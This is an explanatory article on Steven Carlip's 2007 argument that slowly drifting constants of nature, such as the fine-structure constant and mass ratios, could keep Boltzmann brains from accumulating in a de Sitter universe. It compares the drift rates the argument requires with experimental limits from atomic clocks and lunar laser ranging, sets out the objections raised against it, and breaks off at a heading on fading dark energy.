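# Carlip's variable-constants reply to the Boltzmann brain problem

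## Up to early 2007: why endless expansion seemed to predict Boltzmann brains

A Boltzmann brain is a hypothetical observer that forms by a chance thermal or quantum fluctuation instead of through cosmic and biological evolution, as we believe we did. It is named after Ludwig Boltzmann, the nineteenth-century physicist who traced the laws of heat to the random motion of particles. Such a fluctuation is extremely improbable in any given place and moment, but it worries cosmologists because ΛCDM, the standard cosmological model, seems to give the universe an endless future. (Λ stands for the cosmological constant, a fixed energy of empty space, and CDM for cold dark matter.) Ordinary observers need stars, which eventually burn out, while Boltzmann brains need only enough time and space. The model therefore appears to predict that almost every observer who ever exists is a Boltzmann brain, which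 makes it hard to explain why we should be the exception.

In March 2007 the physicist Steven Carlip replied in *Transient Observers and Variable Constants* that the prediction of Boltzmann brains fails if certain constants of nature drift, even at rates far too slow to measure. The calculation behind that prediction begins with the far future of an expanding universe.

### The temperature of empty space

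The expansion of the universe is speeding up, and the simplest explanation is a cosmological constant, Λ. Matter and radiation thin out as space grows, but the energy that Λ represents does not, so it eventually dominates and the expansion rate settles to a constant value, the asymptotic Hubble rate H. In *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology*, the cosmologist Don Page (2007) puts H at one part in about 16 billion per year, or 6 × 10^-11 per year. At that rate, every large distance grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 16 billion years. Physicists call this empty, exponentially expanding spacetime de Sitter space.

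Each observer in de Sitter space has a horizon. Once a galaxy is more than about 16 billion light-years away, the light it emits never reaches us, because the space in between grows faster than the light can cross it. Gary Gibbons and Stephen Hawking showed in 1977 that this horizon, like the edge of a black hole, has an entropy and a temperature. The temperature is ħH/2πk, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and k is Boltzmann's constant. For our universe it is about 2 × 10^-30 kelvin.

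According to the usual reasoning, anything warm fluctuates. The air in a sealed room, for example, could in principle gather in one corner. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements look alike from outside, and a fluctuation that lowers it by ΔS has a probability of roughly e^(-ΔS). A fluctuation that assembles an object of mass M has to draw the energy Mc² from the surrounding heat, which lowers the entropy by Mc²/kT. At the de Sitter temperature, this decrease is about 3 × 10^69 for one kilogram, a little less than the mass of a human brain. Cosmologists call the pure number in the exponent the action, S, and write the probability per unit of spacetime as roughly e^(-S).

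Nobody would expect even one such event in the history of the observable universe so far. But S stays fixed while space grows. Each of the three dimensions stretches as e^(Ht), so the volume grows as e^(3Ht), and the expected number of brains at time t is roughly

n(t) ~ e^(-S + 3Ht).

However large S is, 3Ht eventually exceeds it, and the expected number of brains then grows without limit. For the one-kilogram brain, this happens after about 10^79 years. In a box of fixed size, the wait would be roughly e^(10^69) years, a number with about 10^69 digits, whereas 10^79 has 80. The wait is shorter almost entirely because space grows, and most of that space lies beyond any single observer's horizon.

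Uncertainty about what counts as a brain hardly matters here, because the difference in the number of Boltzmann brains is too large for any definition to close. *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (Carroll 2017) compares two toy universes of the same fixed size, one lasting about as long as ours has so far and the other lasting e^(10^122) seconds. Both contain the same ordinary observers, between 10^11 and 10^124 of them depending on how generously one counts future civilisations and simulated minds. Carroll assumes that about a gram of matter is enough for a brain, which gives a rate of e^(-10^66). The short universe then contains essentially no Boltzmann brains, and the long one contains around e^(10^122).

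### From Boltzmann's worlds to Page's brains

Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 that a bounded mechanical system, left alone for long enough, returns arbitrarily close to its starting state. Ernst Zermelo used the theorem to argue against Boltzmann's statistical explanation of why entropy increases. One of Boltzmann's answers, which he credited in 1895 to his "old assistant, Dr. Schuetz", was that the universe as a whole is in equilibrium and our world is a rare fluctuation within it.

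In 1931, Arthur Eddington found the flaw in explaining our universe's order as a chance fluctuation. Small fluctuations are exponentially more common than large ones, so a universe that contains mathematical physicists by chance should be only as ordered as their existence requires. Our universe is far more ordered than that. Richard Feynman made the same objection to first-year students at Caltech, arguing that if our order were a fluctuation, we should find disorder wherever we looked for the first time, and we do not.

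By 1997 Martin Rees had noted, in the book *Before the Beginning*, that it takes much less to make an observer than an observable universe. The discovery of cosmic acceleration gave the old scenario a concrete setting. In 2002 Dyson, Kleban and Susskind, in *Disturbing Implications of a Cosmological Constant*, treated the region inside our horizon as a sealed box with a maximum entropy of about 10^120. Such a box must repeatedly return to states like its earlier ones, on a timescale of about e^(10^120). They estimated that roughly e^(10^100) microscopic states look just like today's universe, but only e^(10^10) of those could have grown from the orderly beginning supplied by inflation, the burst of rapid expansion with which most cosmologists think our universe began. Almost all the lookalikes would have arisen through a series of extremely unlikely events. Habitable worlds with the same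 chemical elements but a microwave background at 10 degrees instead of 2.7 would be even more common. They concluded that our universe may have no true cosmological constant.

Albrecht and Sorbo (2004), in *Can the universe afford inflation?*, extended the reasoning to a single brain. The most likely fluctuation consistent with everything you know is your brain alone, with false memories, and it would dissolve at once. They credited Barrow and Tipler's 1986 book with a good discussion of the paradox and saw inflation as the only idea that might resolve it, since a single small fluctuation that starts inflation produces a vast universe with many brains in it. Whether inflation is favoured depends on how the probabilities are calculated. Their own calculation favoured it heavily, but the sealed-box method of Dyson and colleagues disfavoured it just as heavily.

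Then Page made the brains much cheaper. Page (2006), in *Susskind's Challenge to the Hartle-Hawking No-Boundary Proposal and Possible Resolutions*, pointed out that a brain need not be a lasting object to have a thought. Two kinds matter for what follows:

- A **brief brain** is a quantum fluctuation of the vacuum that vanishes almost at once. Its matter has to separate from the matching antimatter by about the width of a brain. For one kilogram and 30 centimetres the action, energy times size divided by ħc, is about 10^42.
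- A **long brain** is a thermal fluctuation of de Sitter space and can last. Its action is about 10^69, as in the estimate above.

In an intermediate case, a vacuum fluctuation lasts for the tenth of a second a nerve signal needs to cross the brain, and its action is about 10^50. Brief brains begin to accumulate after about 5 × 10^51 years and outnumber long ones by a factor close to e^(10^69). Both actions depend on constants of nature, and Carlip's reply relies on that dependence.

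### The counting argument

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The laws and constants of physics, Λ among them, hold unchanged for ever.
2. Fluctuations that amount to observers occur at the computed rate, about e^(-S) per unit of spacetime.
3. We should expect to be typical, and so should reason as if we were a random draw from some class of observers.
4. The model therefore predicts that we are Boltzmann brains.

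The first two premises imply an unlimited number of Boltzmann brains in any comoving volume (one that expands along with the galaxies in it), whereas the number of ordinary observers in that volume is finite. With the third premise, which has its own critics, these numbers lead to a prediction about us.

The prediction looks false. Most Boltzmann brains would have jumbled experiences, because there are far more disordered brain states than ordered ones. Page estimates that only about one in 2^1000 would have an experience containing a thousand bits of order. In *Are there Boltzmann brains in the vacuum?*, Davenport and Olum (2010) suggest the simpler test of waiting one second to see whether you still exist.

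### Ways out on offer by early 2007

Page himself proposed that our vacuum may be unstable, in which case a bubble of a different vacuum could form, spread at practically the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Let A be the number of bubbles that form per unit of spacetime, in units where the speed of light is 1. In de Sitter space, the chance that a given spot has survived falls at a rate that approaches (4π/3)A/H³, while volume grows at the rate 3H. If A exceeds 9H⁴/4π, decay outpaces growth, so the expected amount of surviving spacetime per comoving volume stays finite, and so does the expected number of brains. In *Is Our Universe Likely to Decay within 20 Billion Years?*, Page (2006) calculated that the universe would then have a remaining half-life of at most about 19 billion years, and at least a one in a hundred billion chance of ending in any given year.

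Page was uncomfortable with this. If decay were much faster, we would hardly have appeared so late in cosmic history, so A has to fall within a window of about three orders of magnitude. In one model of the decay, this means the mass of a hypothetical particle, the gravitino, must lie in a range only 0.6% wide. The need for observers can explain why A is not larger, but it cannot explain why A is not smaller, because a slowly decaying universe also has ordinary observers as well as Boltzmann brains.

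Other physicists changed how they compared infinite numbers. Under eternal inflation, in which inflation never stops everywhere and new regions like ours keep forming, ordinary observers and Boltzmann brains are both infinite in number, and their ratio depends on the order of counting. Andrei Linde counted at a fixed cosmic time, when young regions full of ordinary observers vastly outnumber old ones. In *Return of the Boltzmann Brains*, Page (2006) compared this to counting people who live a lucid century followed by trillions of senile years. If the population grows fast enough, most people alive at any moment are young and lucid, yet most of the observations in each life are senile ones. Page thought it more natural to count by lives, which brings the problem back, but granted that neither rule was obviously right. Raphael Bousso and Ben Freivogel proposed counting only what lies within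 one observer's horizon, which removes the factor e^(3Ht) and delays the problem enormously.

The third option was that dark energy fades. If the acceleration comes from a field that slowly loses its energy, exponential expansion can end before Boltzmann brains accumulate. Carlip called this the simplest answer, though observations at the time also fitted a true cosmological constant. Davenport and Olum noticed that it solves only part of the problem. Long-lived brains would violate conservation of energy in the cold, flat space left behind, but brief ones would still form in its infinite volume of vacuum.

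By December 2007 Page had listed eleven possible solutions, with Carlip's drifting constants as the eighth. The seventh, from Thomas Banks, also rejects the first premise, by letting the laws of motion depend on time. *Holographic Theories of Inflation and Fluctuations* (2011) later explained that such a theory is attractive because one can alter its far future in infinitely many ways that remove the brains without changing any observable prediction.

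### Does the vacuum fluctuate at all?

Doubts about the second premise are more radical, because they would remove the problem even if every constant stayed fixed. Banks (2007), in *Entropy and initial conditions in cosmology*, suspected that a brain assembled by a thermal fluctuation would not work. The state of a real brain is tied to the rest of the universe by quantum correlations that encode its past, and a chance copy would lack them. Banks thought one could imagine building a refutation on this idea, but had not built one.

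Davenport and Olum considered the brief brains. Mathematically, the vacuum of a large space is a superposition of everything a small region of it might contain, including brains. But such a brain can never send out a lasting signal, because the vacuum would then no longer be the vacuum. It also cannot decohere, which would mean leaving the kind of permanent trace in its surroundings that makes a quantum event definite. It must even undo its thoughts in reverse order so that it leaves nothing behind.

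We would count a person in a perfectly sealed box, who leaves no trace outside either, so leaving no trace may not be enough reason to exclude it. Davenport and Olum also imagine a thousand computers that simulate human thought and then run exactly backwards, and ten that only run forwards. If you know that you are in one of the 1,010, the odds that you are in a reversed machine are 100 to 1 if the reversed computations count as having happened, and zero if they don't. They found neither answer satisfactory and left the question open.

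Boddy, Carroll and Pollack (2014), in *De Sitter Space Without Dynamical Quantum Fluctuations*, argue that the de Sitter vacuum makes no brains at all, whether short-lived or long-lived. They distinguish senses of "fluctuation" that physicists tend to conflate. In a warm gas, the molecules actually move and occasionally form something odd. The de Sitter vacuum is a stationary quantum state, so nothing in it changes over time. The calculated probability of e^(-S) that it contains a brain is the chance that a measuring device would find one, and empty de Sitter space has no measuring devices. Our universe is not yet in that state, but theorems about expanding spacetimes imply that each horizon-sized region settles into it on a timescale set by 1/H. Only a small, finite number of brains could form before then.

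Boddy, Carroll and Pollack (2015), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Don't Fluctuate Into Existence From the De Sitter Vacuum*, state openly that the argument assumes the Everett, or many-worlds, version of quantum mechanics, in which the quantum state is all there is. The question looks different if particles or fields also always have an actual arrangement, because the vacuum gives brain-shaped arrangements a positive probability, as Goldstein, Struyve and Tumulka (2015) observe in *The Bohmian Approach to the Problems of Cosmological Quantum Fluctuations*. Even within the Everett picture, one can describe the same stationary state as a set of histories in which brains come and go. Boddy and colleagues set such descriptions aside because of what they call a tentative conjecture about which events really happen.

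The remaining condition is that the space of possible quantum states be infinite. This holds in ordinary quantum field theory, and plausibly also if our vacuum can eventually decay to one with Λ = 0. It fails for the sealed box of Dyson and colleagues, whose finite entropy suggests a finite number of states. In that case the system does return to earlier states, and Boltzmann brains recur. Deciding between these cases requires a quantum theory of gravity, which nobody has yet. If the space is infinite and the rest of the argument holds, the Boltzmann brain problem goes away even if the constants do not drift.

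## March 2007: Carlip's calculation with slowly drifting constants

Carlip posted the reply as a preprint on 12 March 2007, revised it four times by the end of May and published it that June in the *Journal of Cosmology and Astroparticle Physics*. In the short paper, Carlip accepts most of the opposing argument, including the probability e^(-S) and the growth of space as e^(3Ht). The only change is to let constants of nature drift. The action S depends on those constants, so it drifts too, and 3Ht may never reach S.

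### The action in terms of constants

Take first a brief brain that contains N nucleons (protons and neutrons). Nucleons carry nearly all the mass of ordinary matter, so the energy is about N m_p c², where m_p is the mass of the proton. The size depends on how large atoms are. The natural unit here is the Bohr radius, the typical distance between the electron and the nucleus in a hydrogen atom. It equals ħ/(m_e c α), where m_e is the mass of the electron and α is the fine-structure constant, the dimensionless strength of electromagnetism (about 1/137). An object made of N nucleons is very roughly N^(1/3) Bohr radii wide. Multiplying energy by size and dividing by ħc gives

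S(brief) ≈ N^(4/3) / (μ1 α),

where μ1 is the ratio of the electron's mass to the proton's, about 1/1836.

A 10-kilogram object has N ≈ 6 × 10^27. Then N^(4/3) is about 10^37 and 1/(μ1 α) is about 250,000, so S is about 3 × 10^42. This crude estimate assumes the object is a cube 10 centimetres wide, giving it about the density of lead. At the density of water, the cube would be 22 centimetres wide and S would roughly double, a difference too small to matter here.

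For a long brain, dividing the energy by kT at the de Sitter temperature gives

S(long) ≈ 2πN m_p c² / (ħH),

which for the same object is about 3 × 10^70.

At present values, 3H is about 2 × 10^-10 per year, so with fixed constants 3Ht reaches S after about 10^52 years for brief brains and 10^80 years for long ones. The paper mistakenly uses "anti-de Sitter" for "de Sitter" (anti-de Sitter space has a negative cosmological constant and does not expand in this way), and the figure of 10^42 years at its end conflicts with its earlier figure of 10^52.

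### Letting the constants drift

If S changes with time, the number of brains that form each year in a comoving volume is proportional to e^(-S(t) + 3Ht). That number stops growing if S rises by at least 3H per year.

For brief brains, S is inversely proportional to μ1 α, so a tiny fractional fall in μ1 α raises S by the same fraction. S has to grow by 2 × 10^-10 each year from a total of 3 × 10^42, so μ1 α must fall by a fraction of about 7 × 10^-53 per year, or roughly 10^-52. A weaker electromagnetic force or a lighter electron makes atoms larger, and therefore the brain too. The brain's matter then has to separate further from the matching antimatter, which makes the fluctuation rarer. Had α drifted at this rate since the Big Bang, it would have changed by about one part in 10^42.

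For long brains, it helps to use the Planck mass, √(ħc/G), which combines the constants of quantum theory, relativity and gravity and is about 2 × 10^-8 kilograms. Let μ2 be the ratio of the proton's mass to the Planck mass, about 8 × 10^-20. If H is fixed in Planck units, as it is when the cosmological constant is fixed in those units, then S(long) is proportional to Nμ2. A heavier proton raises the energy needed to form each brain, while the surrounding heat stays the same. Dividing 3H by S, as before, shows that μ2 must rise by a fraction of about 7 × 10^-81 per year, or roughly 10^-80.

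Both conditions must hold, because either kind of brain alone would bring the problem back. A falling α does not affect the long brains, because α does not appear in their action. But under Carlip's formulas, a single change can meet both conditions. If the proton slowly gains mass relative to both the electron and the Planck mass, μ1 falls and μ2 rises by the same fraction. A gain of one part in 10^52 per year would suppress the brief brains, and it would exceed the rate needed to suppress the long brains by 28 orders of magnitude.

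### Why only dimensionless constants count

Carlip states both conditions in pure numbers instead of asking what would happen if ħ, c or H drifted by itself in the formula for long brains. Duff explains the reasons for this in *Comment on time-variation of fundamental constants*. Constants such as c, ħ and G convert one human unit into another, and their values depend on which units we choose. An experiment could detect only a change in a pure number, such as α or a ratio of masses.

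Duff illustrates this with an attempt to measure a changing speed of light. One experimenter uses a ruler with notches one Planck length apart and a clock that ticks once per Planck time, and counts how many notches light passes between ticks. The answer is always one, even if α is changing. A second experimenter marks the ruler and sets the clock in units built from the electron's charge, ħ and G. The answer is now 1/α, so the speed of light appears to change whenever α does. The two experimenters are describing the same world in different units.

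A similarly titled reply, *Comment on the Variation of Fundamental Constants*, objected that a varying speed of light would force a fundamental change in special relativity, and so could not be a mere matter of units. According to Duff, an earlier paper by Carlip and Vaidya accepted that changes in dimensional constants lack an operational definition, but still tried to give some meaning to a changing electron charge. The Boltzmann brain calculation does not depend on who is right, because S is a pure number and only dimensionless combinations of constants can change it.

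We can also use Duff's rule to interpret the experiments on gravity. Astronomers report limits on the drift of G in units that hold the properties of atoms fixed. The underlying pure number is Gm_p²/ħc, which is the square of μ2. If G changes by a small fraction in those units, μ2 changes by half that fraction.

### How far the drift lies below the experimental limits

Uzan (2024), in *Fundamental constants*, traces the idea that constants might vary to Paul Dirac's speculations of 1937 and credits its revival to a 1999 claim by Webb and colleagues that light from distant quasars showed a smaller α in the past. If so, α has been rising, which is the wrong direction for Carlip's first condition unless μ1 fell faster.

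In 2007 Carlip calculated that the required rates of drift were 36 and at least 67 orders of magnitude below the observational limits. That implies limits of about 10^-16 per year for the first condition and 10^-13 per year for the second. Experimenters have since tightened both limits.

The tightest limit on drift in α comes from a single ytterbium ion at Germany's national metrology institute. Filzinger, Dörscher and colleagues (2023), in *Improved limits on the coupling of ultralight bosonic dark matter to photons*, compared the frequencies of two transitions in the ion. One transition leaves a gap in an inner electron shell, close to the heavy nucleus, where relativistic effects are large, so its frequency is unusually sensitive to α. A fractional change in α would change the ratio of the two frequencies by about seven times that fraction. Using 235 days of new data and older measurements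 going back to 2016, Filzinger and colleagues found a drift in α of (1.8 ± 2.5) × 10^-19 per year, which is consistent with zero.

Lide, Hardin and Sanner (2026), in *Optical Ion Clock with Engineered Immunity to Motion-Induced Frequency Shifts*, added a measurement from a separate ytterbium clock in Colorado and obtained (2.4 ± 2.7) × 10^-19 per year. The limit is slightly looser because the second clock adds its own systematic errors, but nobody is likely to believe in a drift detected with only one apparatus.

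Nuclear clocks may eventually do much better. Toscani De Col, Riebner and colleagues built the first stand-alone clock that keeps time by a transition inside an atomic nucleus (*A thorium-229 optical nuclear clock with feedback loop*, 2026). In thorium-229, electromagnetic and nuclear contributions of millions of electronvolts almost cancel, leaving a transition energy of only 8.4 electronvolts. A slight change in α would therefore change the transition energy by a much larger fraction. One estimate of this magnification, quoted in the nuclear-clock review *Colloquium* (2026), is 8,000 ± 2,500.

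The ytterbium ion is still much better for measuring slow drifts. Toscani De Col and colleagues ran their clock for 23 hours and, assuming a magnification of 10,000, found a drift in α of (2 ± 4) × 10^-18 per day. That uncertainty is about 10^-15 per year, several thousand times larger than the ytterbium one. A longer search would be harder because the clock's frequency differs by about 5 parts in 10^13 between runs on different days. Strain in the thorium-bearing crystal seems to be responsible, since the laser passes through a slightly different part of it each time. The team expects better crystals and lasers to improve sensitivity to varying constants by four orders of magnitude.

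The mass ratio μ1 is harder to measure. Physicists measure it by comparing optical clocks with caesium microwave clocks, which are less precise but more sensitive to the mass of the proton. *New Horizons* (2022), a survey of searches for ultralight dark matter, gives the resulting drift in the proton-to-electron mass ratio as (-8 ± 36) × 10^-18 per year. Carlip's first condition concerns the product μ1 α, so this weaker limit applies unless we assume that only α drifts.

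The best evidence on μ2 comes from the Moon. Since 1969, observatories have timed laser pulses that bounce off reflectors left by American astronauts and Soviet rovers. If G were changing, the Moon's orbit would change with it. In *Benefit of New High-Precision LLR Data for the Determination of Relativistic Parameters* (2020), Biskupek, Müller and Torre fitted 27,485 measurements from fifty years and found a drift in G of (-5.0 ± 9.6) × 10^-15 per year. The previous analysis from the same programme had an uncertainty eight times larger. Much of the improvement comes from infrared lasers, which also work near new and full moon, when the older green lasers left gaps. Methods based on the planets are weaker, mainly because nobody knows exactly how much mass the Sun is losing, according to *NovaMoon* (2026), a proposal for a reference station on the Moon.

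The table compares each experimental uncertainty with the drift that a 10-kilogram brain requires. The figure for μ2 is half the uncertainty in G.

| What drifts | Required change per year | Experimental uncertainty per year | Gap in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| α alone | falls by 7 × 10^-53 | 2.5 × 10^-19 | about 34 |
| μ1 alone | falls by 7 × 10^-53 | 3.6 × 10^-17 | about 36 |
| μ2 | rises by 7 × 10^-81 | 4.8 × 10^-15 | about 66 |

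Nearly two decades of progress have hardly changed the comparison. According to *Solar System Experiments in the Search for Dark Energy and Dark Matter* (2025), new lunar reflectors and better ground stations should strengthen the limit on G by a factor of four to ten, which would reduce the 66 orders of magnitude by at most one more.

A smaller brain would need a faster drift, because a smaller S has to grow by a larger fraction to gain the same amount each year. For Carroll's one-gram brain, Carlip's formula for brief brains gives a required rate of about 10^-47 per year, still far below the clock limits. By the same formula, those limits would start to rule out the required drift only for objects as small as about 400 nucleons if α alone changes, or about ten if μ1 does. An object of 400 nucleons is slightly heavier than a molecule of table sugar. For long brains, the limits can't rule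 out the required drift at any size, since even a single proton would require a drift in μ2 of only 4 × 10^-53 per year.

### How the drift has to continue

Carlip's conditions give the drift rate at which the yearly number of brains stops growing. Taking the same formulas a little further shows that this rate is not quite enough to solve the problem. Suppose S rises steadily, as S0 + ct, where S0 is its present value. If c is exactly 3H, the number of new brains per year stays flat at about e^(-S0). This number is extremely small, but it never declines, so the total over an endless future is still infinite.

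If c is larger than 3H, the yearly number shrinks exponentially and the total is finite, about

e^(-S0) / (c - 3H).

If c is twice the threshold rate of 3H, 1/(c - 3H) is about five billion years. The infinite future would then contain only as many brains as five billion years at the present rate, which is effectively none. Even a much smaller excess over 3H would keep the expected total below one, unless it were less than about e^(-3 × 10^42) per year.

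If μ1 α instead falls by the same *fraction* every year, S grows exponentially and eventually overtakes 3Ht however slow the drift is, so the total is always finite. It can still be enormous, though. If the fractional drift is more than about 2.7 times slower than Carlip's threshold, 3Ht rises well above S before S overtakes it again. At a tenth of the threshold rate, the yearly number of brief brains would peak at around e^(4 × 10^43), after some 3 × 10^53 years, and brief brains would far outnumber the ordinary observers in the same volume. The threshold therefore still matters, even though the total no longer diverges below it.

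The yearly changes are tiny, but they add up to large ones. To stay above 3Ht, S has to double within roughly the first 10^52 years. If μ1 stays fixed, α has to halve in that time, from 1/137 to 1/274. The fractional rate of decline can then slow, because a larger S needs a smaller percentage increase to gain the same 3H each year, but the decline can never stop. By the time long brains become a concern, after about 10^80 years, μ1 α would have to be some 10^28 times smaller than it is today.

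## After March 2007: could the constants keep drifting?

Carlip calculated the drift that would keep Boltzmann brains from accumulating, but the calculation gives no reason why the constants would drift in the right direction for 10^52 years and beyond. By the fifth version of the paper, dated 26 May 2007, Carlip had added replies to four physical objections and an appendix with a worked model.

In most theories with changing constants, a constant such as α depends on the value of a modulus, a field that fills all of space. The question is whether a modulus could keep changing so slowly for so long, and what else would change with it.

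### A changing α should change Λ

Charged particles get a small part of their mass from electromagnetism, and each kind of particle contributes to the energy of empty space by an amount that depends on its mass. A change in α should therefore change Λ. Donoghue, in *Spatial gradients in the cosmological constant*, estimated the size of the effect using only energies that experiments had already explored, where the heavy top quark has the largest effect. If α changes by a small amount δ, Λ changes by about 10^52 δ times its present value. If α drifted at Carlip's minimum rate and nothing compensated, Λ would change by its entire present value in about two centuries.

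Banks, Dine and Douglas, in *Time-Varying alpha and Particle Physics*, made a more conservative estimate that counts only energies up to the scale of the nuclear force. Too large a vacuum energy would have disrupted the early stages of galaxy formation, so they concluded that α cannot have changed by more than about one part in 10^37 since then. Carlip remarks in a footnote that the required drifts fall "comfortably below" this limit. That is true of the past, because the drift adds up to only one part in 10^42 since the Big Bang. But the limit applies to the total change, not the yearly rate. A drift at Carlip's minimum rate would exceed it after about 10^15 years, and his reply requires the drift to continue for far longer.

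Carlip's main reply is that the known contributions to the vacuum energy are far larger than the observed Λ, so something must cancel them almost exactly, and nobody knows what. If the cancellation is an accident, a drifting α would spoil it, so the constants can hardly drift. If some dynamical process keeps Λ small, that process might also compensate for the drift. Jacob Bekenstein had answered Banks and colleagues in much the same way in *Fine-structure constant variability, equivalence principle and cosmology*.

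Banks and colleagues had anticipated this reply. An α that changes is in effect a field, so the unknown process would have to cancel the vacuum energy at every value of the field instead of at just one. In his earlier review, *The fundamental constants and their variation*, Uzan describes this as "the fine tuning of a function" instead of one parameter. A process that cancelled the energy of all such fields would also rule out inflation and the Higgs mechanism, which both need fields whose energy depends on their value.

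One can measure the difficulty by writing the vacuum energy as a series in powers of the change in α. To allow a change of one part in 10,000, Banks and colleagues found that roughly the first ten terms would have to vanish. By the same reckoning, more than a hundred would have to vanish for α to halve, as Carlip's scenario requires within about 10^52 years. *Exacerbating the cosmological constant problem with interacting dark energy* (2016) treats each term as a separate tuning and multiplies their probabilities.

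Donoghue pointed out that several constants could change together so that their effects on Λ cancel, but knew of no reason why they should. The drift that Carlip's reply needs is therefore still possible, but not shown to be likely. If the drift did change Λ, a fall in Λ would suppress the brains further, while a rise would make space grow faster and work against the effect of the drift in α.

### Constants that freeze

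A modulus also has to keep moving after Λ takes over the expansion, and in the best-known models it stops. Sandvik, Barrow and Magueijo, in *A Simple Varying-alpha Cosmology*, let the electron's charge depend on a field ψ that obeys

ψ̈ + 3Hψ̇ = (a push from matter),

where each dot stands for a rate of change. The term 3Hψ̇ acts like friction, so physicists call it Hubble friction. In the era when matter dominates, the push wins and α rises slowly. Once Λ dominates, matter thins out exponentially and the push disappears, but the friction remains, and α settles to a constant.

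This behaviour is common. Barrow and Mota, in *Qualitative Analysis of Universes with Varying Alpha*, showed that in this theory α levels off whenever distances grow exponentially or as a power of time greater than 2/3. Barrow and Lip (2011), in *A Generalized Theory of Varying Alpha*, found the same freezing in a broader family of models. Carlip concedes that such models cannot solve the Boltzmann brain problem, although a constant that freezes slowly might leave more time for vacuum decay to solve it.

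The field can keep changing if it has its own potential, an energy that depends on the field's value and drives it toward lower energy. Barrow and Li (2008), in *Varying-Alpha Cosmologies with Potentials*, added an exponential potential and found that α then changes forever, even with a constant Λ. But α rises, which makes brief brains more common, and eventually no atoms are stable.

Reversing the direction of the drift would not make the model work, because the drift is also too slow. In the far future α grows as t^(2/λ), where λ sets the steepness of the potential, and observations require λ to be at least about a million. Between now and 10^52 years from now, α would change by only about 0.02%, but Carlip needs it to change by a factor of two.

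In the original model without a potential, α falls if electric energy outweighs magnetic energy in dark matter. It falls so fast that the field comes to dominate the expansion of the universe, and Barrow and Li regard that version as ruled out.

### The model in Carlip's appendix

Carlip's appendix describes a modulus that keeps rolling in the right direction, and tests whether quantum fluctuations would push it back. The model sets 1/α = φ/b, where φ is the field and b is a constant. The action of a brief brain is then proportional to the field, S = aφ, with a = N^(4/3)/(μ1 b). (In this section's formulas, ħ and c equal 1.)

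The potential is linear, V = -kφ. Hubble friction balances the push from the slope, so φ rises steadily at the rate k/3H, and S rises at the rate ak/3H. With fluctuations left out, the drift meets Carlip's threshold when this rate reaches 3H.

Quantum fluctuations give φ a random kick of about H/2π in each Hubble time (1/H, about 16 billion years). The kicks differ from one region of space to another. After a time t, the values of φ follow a bell curve whose centre has moved by kt/3H and whose width is √(H³t)/2π. The centre moves in proportion to t and the width grows only as √t, so in a typical region the drift eventually exceeds the total random change in φ.

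The average number of brains, however, gives great weight to the unusual regions where φ has lagged behind, because brains are exponentially more common there. Averaging e^(-aφ) over the bell curve gives

e^(-S̄) × e^(a²H³t/8π²),

where S̄ is the action without the kicks. The second factor has the same effect as a faster expansion. In place of H, the formula for the number of brains now contains

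H(1 + H²a²/24π²).

Equation A.6 of the paper omits one factor of H and adds H²a²/24π² directly to H, which mixes quantities with different units. The slip is harmless because the rest of the appendix correctly treats H²a²/24π² as a pure number that has to be small.

At the threshold, a = 9H²/k, so the correction is roughly H⁶/k². A steeper slope makes the correction smaller but also makes the vacuum energy change faster. If ε is the fractional change in Λ per Hubble time, the correction is about 10^-120/ε. The correction and the change in Λ can both be very small. If Λ changes by one part in 10^60 per Hubble time, the correction is also about one part in 10^60.

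Even this slope changes Λ substantially over a long enough time. Carlip suggests this might not happen for 10^130 years, but that figure corresponds to an ε of about 10^-120, for which the jitter is no longer negligible. If ε is 10^-60, Λ changes substantially after about 10^70 years. Since the vacuum energy falls in this model, the change would suppress Boltzmann brains further.

Carlip calls the model "greatly oversimplified" and names one important omission, its stability under quantum corrections. The problem with Λ recurs here, because the ordinary effect of α on the vacuum energy would add a far steeper slope to the potential than the one Carlip assumes, unless something cancelled it. The model also covers only α, so it doesn't address long brains. However, making 1/α proportional to φ is a modest choice. If 1/α grew as φ² instead, S would grow as t² without the kicks, and would eventually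 overtake the growth of space however gentle the slope.

### What the drift does to the rest of physics

A drift that continues forever eventually changes the physics that brains depend on. Today the electric repulsion between two protons is about 10^36 times stronger than their gravitational attraction. Carlip estimates that if 1/α grows steadily at the minimum rate, the two forces become comparable after about 10^90 years, although the paper's formulas give a time nearer 10^88 years. Some physicists conjecture that gravity can never be the stronger force, in which case new physics would have to intervene.

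Chemistry would have changed long before then. After 10^80 years of this drift, with the electron's mass fixed, a hydrogen atom would have a radius of about 40 light-years. Carlip concludes that far-future brains would look nothing like the observers we know, and might not be possible.

The same extrapolation exposes the assumption, in the formula for brief brains, that a brain's size depends on the size of its atoms. An object packed as densely as an atomic nucleus would have a size that hardly depends on α, so a falling α would not make it rarer. Its action would also be lower to begin with. No one knows whether such an object could think, and Carlip admits to having "only a limited understanding" of what an observer requires.

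### Letting gravity weaken

In December 2007, Barrow and Shaw cited Carlip and offered a different kind of drift. Their paper, *Some Late-time Asymptotics of General Scalar-Tensor Cosmologies*, studied theories in which a field sets the strength of gravity. The simplest is Brans-Dicke theory, which has a fixed parameter ω. The larger ω is, the more closely gravity follows Einstein's theory. Radio tracking of the Cassini spacecraft suggests that ω must exceed about 40,000.

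In this theory, a constant vacuum energy makes distances grow as t^(ω + 1/2). This power law looks exponential today, but it does not produce de Sitter space. G falls as 1/t², and the expansion rate H falls as 1/t. The horizon's temperature is proportional to H, so it falls towards zero.

The action of a long brain is proportional to 1/H, so it grows in proportion to t, while the logarithm of the volume grows only as the logarithm of t. The total number of thermal fluctuations over an endless future is therefore finite, and for anything as large as a brain it is effectively zero. Barrow and Shaw found the same result in other theories of this type, provided ω does not grow too fast as gravity weakens.

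The mass ratio μ2 falls in Barrow and Shaw's model, whereas Carlip needs it to rise. The difference is that Carlip holds H fixed in Planck units, while Barrow and Shaw let it decay.

Their drift is also much easier to test. With ω at 40,000, G would fall by about 3 parts in 10^15 per year once Λ dominates, about a third of the present uncertainty from lunar laser ranging. With expected improvements, lunar laser ranging could detect or exclude a drift of this size, although a larger ω would make the drift slower.

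However, Barrow and Shaw considered only thermal fluctuations. The action of a brief brain contains neither H nor G, so the chance of one per unit of spacetime stays fixed at about e^(-3 × 10^42). The volume still grows without limit, roughly as the 120,000th power of time when ω is 40,000. Brief brains would begin to accumulate after something like e^(10^37) years instead of 10^52, but their total number would still be infinite.

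Combining the two ideas would work better than either alone. If space grows only as a power of time, it is enough for a falling α to raise S faster than the logarithm of time. Even a drift that keeps slowing down could do that.

### Dark energy that fades

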